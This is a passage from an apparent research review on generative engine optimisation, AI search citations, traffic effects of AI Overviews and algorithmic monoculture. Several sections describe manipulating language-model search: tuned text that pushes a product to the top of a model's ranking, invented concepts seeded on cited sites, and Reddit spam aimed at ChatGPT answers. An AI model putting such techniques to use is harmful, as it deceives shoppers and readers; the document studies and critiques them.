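Both GEO studies skipped the first step by giving the pages directly to the model. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) included it by building a search system with 171,003 web pages. The system finds candidate pages by matching words, a model reorders them, and GPT-5 mini writes an answer from the top ten. The researchers took pages that had reached the top ten, edited them without knowing the query, and ran the same search again.

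On average, rewriting the main text reduced the share of pages in the first search's top 20 from 58% to 53%, and the share cited in the answer from 50% to 47%. Some edits replaced common words with rare ones, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating", so the page no longer matched what people type. The relative loss at the search step was 9% with word matching, 2% with a search that compares meanings, and 5% with a mix of the two.

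The choice of pages also put GEO at a disadvantage here. Every page started in the top ten, so an edit could push a page out but could not bring a new one in. Other edits did help. Changing only titles, descriptions, headings and markup raised the share of pages in the first search's top 20 by 22% and citations by 2%. A method that tailored its edits to each step raised the share of cited pages from 50% to 58%. Much of this is ordinary SEO, so SEO still matters for AI search.

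### Why one score can't serve every system

Some tools rate a page's chances of being cited in AI search without querying any AI system. Tannenbaum argues that such a score can't predict citations, because systems differ in how often they find the page. Suppose two systems each cite a page 40% of the time when they find it. If one finds it for 50% of questions and the other for 5%, the first cites it in 20% of its answers and the second in 2%.

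Tannenbaum compared the citations that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity gave for 15 prompts on 6 June 2026. Of the 528 pages cited, 96.4% appeared in only one system's citations. The average Jaccard overlap between two systems was below 0.01, whereas the overlap between one system's citations on consecutive days was 0.33. ChatGPT cited the most pages, but on prompts that all four systems answered, its citations included only 43% of all the pages cited.

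The overlap is probably higher for most subjects. All 15 prompts were about software for measuring visibility in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells, and Grossman and colleagues found more overlap between Google's search products. Like other audits of final citations, Tannenbaum's study can't show whether a system left out a page because it never retrieved it or because it chose other pages. Still, both studies support the advice in Chen and Chen's *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) to plan for each system separately.

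### Text tuned to a model's rankings

Some methods repeatedly adjust a product's text until a model ranks it higher. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, lists of ten Amazon products and added tuned text to the last product in each list. That product came first about 80% of the time with the most effective kind of text, but never reached the top five without added text.

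Martinez points out that the list was fixed and the target always started last, so the result concerns ranking, not discovery. The added text can also include made-up reviews, which would deceive shoppers on a real site.

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on newer systems. The team, which includes several of the method's developers, invented 80 brands and published six pages about the same product for each, one in the original wording and five rewritten in different ways. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then ranked the pages. The tuned page came first for 66% to 76% of brands and the original for 0% to 10%, compared with 17% expected by chance.

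This shows that rewriting a page can still change what current systems choose once they open it. The researchers supplied the addresses, so it doesn't show whether the systems would find the page themselves. The researchers had also used ChatGPT's own rankings to tune some of the text. The effect on Gemini is especially uncertain. With equal prices, the tuned page won for 82.5% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders, one of which listed the tuned page first.

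The three systems also disagreed about individual brands, with any two choosing the same winning version for only 49% to 66% of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, ranked the tuned version last on average and put the original first for 45% of brands. A seller who tunes a page for ChatGPT could therefore lose recommendations from Claude.

### When competitors optimise too

Suppose two sellers with equally good products share 100 recommendations. If neither or both optimise their pages, each gets 50. If only one does, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. Optimising costs a seller the value of 10 recommendations. The table shows what each seller has left after paying for any optimisation.

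| | B leaves its page alone | B optimises |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves its page alone | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| A optimises | A 60, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

A is 10 better off if it optimises, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. But when both optimise, each has 40 instead of the 50 it would have if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises only if the edit gains more than it costs. If optimising alone won just 5 extra recommendations, both sellers would do better to leave their pages alone. Given the results of Puerto and colleagues, many ordinary style edits may gain less than they cost.

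Puerto and colleagues also took sets of up to ten competing pages and varied how many used an edit. The average gain from the two most effective edits shrank towards zero as more pages adopted them. Much of this drop is unavoidable, since ten pages can't all move up the same list.

An average change of zero can include large gains and losses for individual sellers. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They see this as an opportunity for small websites, which struggle to reach the top of Google. Readers would benefit too if the smaller sites had better information, but the study did not test whether they did.

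Readers learn more if both sellers publish a missing price or a genuine test result, even though neither seller gains recommendations, but the answers get worse if both invent statistics. Kong and colleagues used an automated check for numbers that the product specifications did not support, and it flagged all 80 pages produced by the method that adds statistics. The instructions for that method allowed hypothetical data. If invented numbers win recommendations, competition also pressures honest sellers to invent their own.

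Martinez proposes four conditions for acceptable optimisation: the facts stay true, readers can verify the evidence, the page contains no hidden commands to the model, and the seller discloses its commercial interest and describes rivals fairly.

### Claims of success

Companies that sell GEO services have an interest in reporting large gains, and the market's growth doesn't prove that their methods work. Martinez describes a website where visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owner optimised some pages. Visits to the unedited pages also rose 3.5-fold, because ChatGPT was growing. A statistical model estimated that the edits multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo test could not rule out chance (p = 0.16). Without the unedited pages as a comparison, the owner could have credited the whole increase to GEO.

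The choice of prompt can also make a result look better than it is. Martinez reviews a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the prompt named them. When the prompt asked only for a type of product, which is the relevant test for a client who wants new customers, ChatGPT mentioned them 3.3% of the time.

None of the 45 studies in the review found a technique that had a lasting effect across several platforms on how often AI systems find a page or on what readers do next.

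### Questions that few pages cover

A page is much more likely to be chosen when it has almost no competition. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools already cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week. Posts on other topics mostly had no such effect.

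Competition probably explains much of the difference. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so any search for it would lead to the researchers' posts. Similarly, a few posts can make up most of what a search returns for a new company or an obscure supplement. Few people may ask about any one of these subjects, but those who do have little else to check the answer against.

Companies already try this. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide companies had spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. This kind of spam needs only a forum that assistants tend to cite, not a persuasive product page. Knowing that a campaign exists doesn't tell us how many answers it changed.

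Google has responded by extending its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026). The article also covers a Cornell Tech paper on why such rules are hard to enforce at the source. For example, a paid recommendation in a forum post can look like a genuine one, and Google can't exclude the whole forum without losing the genuine recommendations too.

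AI companies can also filter what their systems retrieve. Martinez cites a defence that compares the retrieved documents with each other. It cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80%, with little loss of accuracy, but it has fewer documents to compare when only two or three pages exist. A stricter filter against promotional text would catch more spam, but it could also exclude a small firm whose website is the only accurate description of what it sells.

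## What users do after the answer: clicks, visits and choices

A default matters only if people act on it. Suppose someone asks which running shoe to buy, and the assistant recommends Brooks and links to a review site. The user may click the link, end the search there, or buy the recommended shoe. One outcome doesn't imply another, since a user can buy Brooks without clicking anything, and a user who ends the search may be satisfied or may have given up. Browsers record clicks and when a search ends, so researchers know much more about those than about purchases and opinions.

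### How many people use these answers

Google says that AI Overviews reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest.

In the international survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called chatbots their main source. Use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, and lowest in the oldest, at 5%.

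Shopping use seems to be more common. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Shopping requests can still be a small share of ChatGPT conversations if many people make them only occasionally.

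### A randomised test of AI Overviews

The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They paid 1,065 people in the US to install an extension in desktop Chrome, then tracked each person's browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned people to one of three versions of Google. A control group of 396 saw the normal results. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent all searches by the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

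Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. The table uses the April draft to compare the first two groups on those searches. Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid links to other websites.

| Outcome | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on sponsored links per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

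Overviews therefore reduced organic clicks by 38% and made searches 33% more likely to end without a click. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and PPC Land reports the new figures as 39.8% and 34.5%. Across all searches, including those without an overview, the April figures show about 19% fewer clicks in the control group (0.52 per search) than in the group with overviews hidden (0.64).

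Because the assignment was random, differences in people's habits or questions are unlikely to explain the result. The two groups also clicked at similar rates on searches that produced no overview, where the extension changed nothing. They averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference that chance could easily produce. More than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

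The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. In searches where Google placed the overview there, people clicked 0.32 times per search with it and 0.60 times without it. Where Google placed it lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Because Google decides the position, the two sets of searches may also differ in the questions people asked. Links inside the overviews did little to make up for the lost clicks. In an article about the revised results, Agarwal and Sen put these links' share at about 8% of all clicks.

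The experiment is less informative about shopping. In the June revision, the effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. For searches to buy something or complete a task, about 12% of the total, the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

People with and without overviews were equally satisfied, rating Google Search at about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without a measurable improvement for users. But the survey asked about Google as a whole, and an overview that saved a few seconds on some searches might not change that rating. The researchers also didn't test whether people found correct answers.

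Many people assigned to AI Mode uninstalled the extension or got around it, some by adding another extension that restored plain results. Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group, and rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower. The people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the first to leave, so average satisfaction might have been even lower if everyone had stayed. The effect of their leaving on the click rate is less clear, and Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory.

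### Browsing records, Wikipedia and Reddit

Earlier evidence came from observing people without changing what they saw. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of their visits to results pages with an AI overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

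Pew's click rates are lower than Agarwal and Sen's partly because Pew counted only the next page a person opened. The bigger difference is that Pew compared searches that produced an overview with other searches that didn't. Someone who asks a simple factual question may click less whether or not an overview appears. In a later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted for each person's habits and for the length and form of the query, and the gap in clicks remained. Those adjustments can't fully account for what people wanted to know. The researchers also had to rerun the March searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so some people may have originally seen a different page.

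Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that differences between the searches that show overviews and those that don't explain little of Pew's gap. When overviews were hidden, its participants clicked an average of 0.61 times on searches that would have shown one and 0.66 times on the others.

Because so few people open the cited sources, most errors in an overview will go unnoticed. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery split overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%, though the researchers' software may have missed some of the text.

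Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the loss for one large website. They counted visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles before and after May 2024, when Google launched overviews for everyone in the US. They then compared the change with the change for the same articles in German and in French. This method is called difference-in-differences, and in their version the effect is a ratio:

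Effect = (English after / English before) / (German after / German before) − 1

If English visits fell from 100 to 90 while German visits fell from 100 to 95, the effect would be 0.90/0.95 − 1, or about −5.3%. The actual estimates were −5.45% relative to German visits and −4.82% relative to French visits, equivalent to about 100 million fewer search visits a month.

This design rules out anything that affects both languages in the same proportion, such as declining interest in a topic, but not a change that affected mainly English readers, such as a faster move from Google to ChatGPT. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. An earlier version of the paper used all page views, compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and found a fall of about 15%. In the latest version, a comparison with Japanese over a shorter period still gives 16.5%.

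A 5% fall in Wikipedia's search visits is compatible with the 38% fall in clicks in the experiment, because most searches didn't produce an overview. Pew found one on 18% of searches. If overviews cut clicks by 38% on those searches, and people click about equally often on all kinds of search, total clicks would fall by about 7%.

Reddit, by contrast, may have gained from overviews. Google keeps Reddit's adult communities out of overviews but not out of ordinary results. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared these communities with the rest of Reddit before and after August 2024, when overviews spread to six more countries. Relative to the adult communities, daily comments in the others rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

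The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built on opinions and personal experience as in those built on facts. The researchers argue that a summary can replace a fact but not a whole discussion, so summarizing a discussion makes some readers want to see the original. After Google launched AI Mode, which can answer follow-up questions, the experience-based communities' advantage disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of commenters.

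Adult communities are an unusual comparison group, and anything else that helped only the general communities after August 2024 would produce the same result. The finding is also about comments rather than visits. Reddit could lose many visitors who only wanted a quick answer and still gain some who comment, so this finding doesn't contradict the experiment.

### Google's objections

Google rejected Pew's findings. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and said the company had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. Google has good reason to question Pew's set of searches, but the objection doesn't apply to the experiment's main comparison, which randomized who saw the overviews.

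Google also argues that overviews lead people to search more, which could keep total clicks stable even if each search produces fewer. Agarwal and Sen found no clear change in the number of searches. Over two weeks, people in the control group made about 16 organic clicks on searches with an overview, while those with overviews hidden made about 23.5 on the same kinds of search, so any extra searching did not make up the difference. Two weeks is too short to show whether overviews gradually bring more people to Google.

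Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable year-over-year", but published no figures. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that overviews had launched in the US more than a year earlier, so the comparison year already included some of their effect. 9to5Google reported Google's statement alongside an estimate from the analytics company Similarweb that worldwide search traffic fell by about 15% in the year to June 2025. That estimate includes declines from all causes, not only overviews.

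Google also argues that the remaining clicks are more valuable, because people who still click want more detail. If overviews mostly removed worthless clicks, hiding the overviews should bring back visits that end quickly. The June revision tested this by comparing how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. The researchers couldn't see whether visitors subscribed or bought anything, which is what many website owners care about most.

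### From recommendations to shop visits

For products, clicks on an assistant's links are a poor measure of its influence, because people often look for the product themselves. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked consenting users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later browsing. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how AI answers affect consumers.

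One study covered brand recommendations that an assistant made to people who had shown no sign of interest in the brand during the previous week. Over the next seven days, 7.2% of these recommendations were followed by a Google search for the brand, compared with 2.9% in similar periods a few weeks earlier. Visits to the brand's own website rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and visits to a retailer's page for the brand from 0.8% to 1.8%. A passing mention raised searches by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a recommendation. Searches for similar brands that the answer didn't name rose by only 0.6 points, so a general interest in that kind of product doesn't explain the increase.

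The order of the brands made almost no difference. Searches rose by 2.1 points for the first brand in an answer, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for later ones. These figures cover passing mentions as well as recommendations, so they don't isolate the value of being an assistant's first choice. But they suggest that appearing anywhere in an answer can be valuable.

A second study, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), followed people to product pages at twenty large retailers. When an assistant named a product at a shop that the person hadn't visited for a week, 2.07% of answers led to a visit to that product's page within a day. The usual rate was 0.02%. On days when these people opened any product page at the shop, they saw a product from their own answer 44% of the time, but one from a similar answer given to someone else only 1.5% of the time.

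A shop usually can't tell when an assistant was involved in a visit. After an answer recommended a shop or one of its products, 89% of visits to the shop showed no sign of the assistant's link, and more than half followed a web search. A shop that counts only visits through ChatGPT's links would therefore miss most of ChatGPT's influence.

These are large relative effects on small numbers. About 98 of every 100 answers did not lead to a visit to the product's page within a day, though some people may have bought it later, in an app or in a shop. The studies are observational, so they can't fully exclude people who had decided on a brand before they asked. In 8% of the second study's matched cases, shoppers had named the product themselves earlier in the conversation, and leaving those cases out barely changed the result.

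### Experiments on choices and opinions

Salvi and colleagues directly tested how recommendations affect choices. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

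| Version | People who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to be subtle | 40.7% |

Putting a book first in the chatbot's list had little effect, and the difference from the search engine was not statistically significant. Persuasive wording had a very large effect. People therefore seem much less sensitive to position than the AI shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested. An option that an assistant calls "my pick", as ChatGPT often does, may influence people more than one at the top of a neutral list. But the 61.2% comes from models told to sell particular books, so it doesn't measure how often people follow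 ordinary advice.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. When people then learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. A free book is a low-stakes choice, though, and people may resist more when they are spending a lot of their own money.

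The framing of an answer can also shift opinions. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search pages on four disputed health topics to 2,004 people. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The researchers report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

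Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable (d = 0.25), and those that stressed harms made them less favourable (d = 0.27). Both effects are small. With a d of 0.25, about 60% of the people who saw the summary would be more favourable than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do (d = 0.21) and which policies they supported (d = 0.23).

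Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a smaller effect on attitudes (d = 0.10 for benefits, which could be chance, and d = 0.17 for harms). The summaries were deliberately one-sided. Many real overviews are more balanced, though Grossman and colleagues found that some open with a plain yes or no.

Advice from an assistant doesn't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another person, and some decided without a discussion. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed the donations. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.3 or larger, so it could easily have missed an effect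 as small as the one on health attitudes.

### Purchases and beliefs

None of the browsing studies recorded what people bought. A visit to a product's page may lead to a purchase, a comparison with a rival or nothing. Even a purchase doesn't prove that the assistant influenced the buyer, who might have chosen the same brand without it. Iannelli and Ai suggest a test in which an assistant randomly picks which of several suitable products to name. With order records from the shops, researchers could then count the purchases that each recommendation caused.

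We can learn even less about beliefs from traffic. When someone sees an overview and closes the page, the record looks the same whether they accepted the answer, doubted it or barely read it. Xu, Dash and colleagues measured attitudes in a single session, which can't show how long a change lasts or what happens after someone has read hundreds of summaries. Agarwal and Sen compared groups that differed only in whether they saw overviews, but their final survey asked about the search experience and attitudes to AI, not about the subjects people had looked up. A similar experiment could also ask about those subjects a few weeks later, then compare how accurate people's answers were and how much they agreed with each other.

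## Models of how defaults add up

A recommendation can be good for each person who gets it and still change a market when millions get it. If assistants name only one of several equally good brands, the others lose sales. The browsing studies recorded no purchases, so researchers have to estimate such combined effects with models, whose results depend on their assumptions.

### A model of market share

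Suppose people put a share q of their buying decisions in a market to assistants and follow the advice in a share f of those cases. Everyone else chooses as before. If a brand had a share s of the market and gets a share r of the recommendations, then

new share = (1 − qf)s + qfr

The table uses invented numbers, with q = 0.2 and f = 0.5, so advice determines one purchase in ten. Each row is a separate case.

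| Brand | Old share | Share of recommendations | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large brand | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Small brand | 2% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Brand never recommended | 10% | 0% | 9% |

The change in share is qf(r − s), so a brand gains whenever its share of recommendations, r, exceeds its share of the market, s. The same advice raises the large brand's sales by a tenth and nearly quadruples the small brand's. A brand that assistants never recommend loses a tenth of its sales, whatever its size.

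Market data give s, and audits such as Parikh's measure r, at least for prompts that ask for a single name, but there is only rough evidence for q. The estimate that about 23% of US consumers made a purchase with AI help in one month suggests a q well below 0.23, because those people also bought many things without AI help.

The value of f is a guess. The nearest measurement comes from Iannelli and Ai, who found that visits to a brand's website rose by 2.4 percentage points after a recommendation, but some people in the study may not have been shopping. If f were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the large brand would rise only to 30.3% and the small one to 2.6%, though that would still increase the small brand's sales by more than a quarter.

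The model also assumes that people who follow the advice would otherwise have bought the same brands as everyone else. If people who ask about running shoes are already more likely than others to buy Brooks, the advice changes fewer purchases than the formula predicts.

### Several assistants

With several assistants, r is the average of how often each one recommends the brand, weighted by the number of decisions it handles. If one assistant recommends the brand 60% of the time and another that handles as many decisions never does, r is 30%. If the brand already had 30% of the market, its share doesn't change.

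Agreement between assistants also makes sudden changes larger. Suppose a brand would have 30% of the market without any advice, but has 33% because four equally popular assistants each recommend it 60% of the time. If one of them drops the brand after an update, its share falls to 31.5%. If all four drop it, perhaps because they learned from the same new data, its share falls to 27%. Updates can have such effects, as the Gemini update did in the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built.

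Real assistants are only partly independent. The three systems Żatuchin tested had the same leading brand on about 60% of questions, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Four assistants therefore provide fewer than four independent choices. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that AI agents' choices are more uniform than people's, but notes that few studies have examined the effect on total demand.

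### When rivals use the same ranking

Shared advice can lead to worse choices overall even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model of hiring. Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The two evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

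In an invented example of what can go wrong, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the firm that goes first hires the excellent candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, its rival hires that person 70% of the time, 60% because its evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first and 10% because the only person ranked higher has just taken the other job. One of the firms therefore hires the excellent candidate in 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 88% of cases. If both use the algorithm, the figure is 70 + 15 = 85%, because both firms miss the excellent candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last.

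When both firms use the shared algorithm, each has a 42.5% chance of making the good hire. If both went back to their own evaluators, each would have a 44% chance, but a firm that went back alone would have only 40.5%. Using the algorithm is therefore each firm's best choice, even though both end up worse off than if neither used it, as with sellers who all optimise their pages.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof assumes two conditions. When two independent rankings have different top candidates, each ranking's top candidate must still be better, on average, than its second. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better in total if neither used it. A near-perfect algorithm would still improve hiring,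 because both firms would hire the best candidates.

The losses in the paper's worked examples are small. In one, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In one standard model of how rankings go wrong, sharing the algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there.

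The result applies to assistants only when the things they recommend are scarce. A runner who buys a pair of Brooks doesn't stop the next one from buying the same model. But a flat has one tenant and a good plumber has limited time, so people who all get the same ranking compete for the same few flats or plumbers and overlook others that may be just as good.

### Rejected everywhere

Monoculture can also harm particular people, because someone whom one algorithm rejects may face the same algorithm at the next employer. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it as a ratio:

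H = share of people rejected by every decision-maker / share expected if the decisions were independent

If three employers each reject half of the applicants independently, 12.5% of applicants will be rejected by all three. If 25% are, twice the rate expected from independent decisions, H is 2. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate examples of the same kind. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so an accuracy test would have missed the difference. Building several systems on one shared model gave mixed results. In tests with photographs, systems trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same people.

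Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the effect in real decisions. They obtained about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually ends an applicant's chances. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any, more than chance would produce. The researchers then calculated the result each applicant would have received from every model. Each person would have received a recommendation from at least one model, but people would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

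Part of the cause is that models and test results are reused. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, and pymetrics kept people's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. These are not language models, but *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites an experiment in which some applicants were rejected by every language model tested. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a field experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large US firms. Its rejection rates were close to those expected if the firms had decided independently.

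Researchers could use the same ratio for brands. Suppose three assistants each leave out 80 of 100 small brands. If they did so independently, about 51 brands would be missing from all three. If they all left out the same brands, 80 would be missing from all three, and H would be about 1.6. Craftsman was in this position in the drill lists that Malthouse and colleagues collected. A brand can still sell through shops and advertisements, so the harm depends on how many buyers use only an assistant.

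### Knowledge collapse

The worry about information is that people will stop looking for what assistants leave out. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is worth looking for.

Peterson's model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people decide whether to learn traditionally, learn through AI or not learn. Traditional learning gives a random point from the whole curve. Learning through AI costs less but gives only points within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than 40% of the curve. The public's picture of the truth comes from the 100 most recent points. People earn more if their point makes that picture more accurate, so rare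 knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. They learn of this change in value gradually, from earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the current public picture as the full range of what there is to know.

The Hellinger distance measures how far the public picture is from the truth. It is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves with no overlap. The distance was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. The last figure is about 4.4 times the first, not 3.2 times, as the paper states. Faster learning about the value of rare knowledge partly offset the effect of cheaper AI.

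The outcome depends heavily on two assumptions: how much of the range of knowledge AI covers, and whether new generations replace old ones. If AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the middle, it does little harm. Without new generations, the public loses some rare knowledge, but the loss doesn't keep growing. Both assumptions are guesses, as is the price advantage. Wright and colleagues measured how varied models' claims are, but nobody can convert their figures into a cut-off point on Peterson's curve.

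People may also add less to public knowledge if they no longer need to work things out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who study a problem to learn about their own situation and, as a by-product, add a little to what everyone knows. In the model, an AI agent's recommendations replace that study, so the addition to public knowledge is lost too. For example, a developer who accepts an agent's choice of database doesn't write a blog post comparing three databases.

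*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) calls this a real risk but objects that the model's result depends on how much AI reduces people's effort, which the model's developers did not measure. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge itself, which the paper considers increasingly hard to defend.

### Feedback through new text

Recommendations can influence later recommendations, because people write about what they buy and developers train new models on what people write. In the share model, this makes r depend on s. In an invented example, suppose two brands split a market 60 to 40 and qf is again 0.1. In each round, the assistant learns from the latest market shares, and people who don't follow its advice buy in proportion to those shares.

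| The assistant's recommendations | Split in the first round | Leader's market share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Match market shares | 60/40 | 60% |
| Exaggerate them (proportional to their squares) | 69/31 | 72% |
| Flatten them (proportional to their square roots) | 55/45 | 56% |

Feedback therefore concentrates a market only if assistants exaggerate the leader's popularity, and the evidence on that is mixed. The Italian audit by Monaco and colleagues found more mentions for popular brands, but the models in Parikh's study often picked a brand other than the best-known one. Feedback is most plausible in software, because later models may learn from the code that agents write. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* found an advantage for popular tools, which is consistent with feedback, but the study did not observe the feedback itself.

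In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether a variety of models slows the damage done when AI models train on AI-written text. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

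A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, because it had all the data, but then deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. Sixteen models, each with little data, started badly but improved over time. With a larger model, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round reduced the damage and narrowed the differences, but variety still helped in the long run.

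These models had 124 to 355 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant. Predicting Wikipedia well is also not the same as offering many ideas. The copies differed because each had learned from different text, whereas competing companies train on much of the same web. Four commercial assistants therefore probably provide less of this protection than four models in the experiment.

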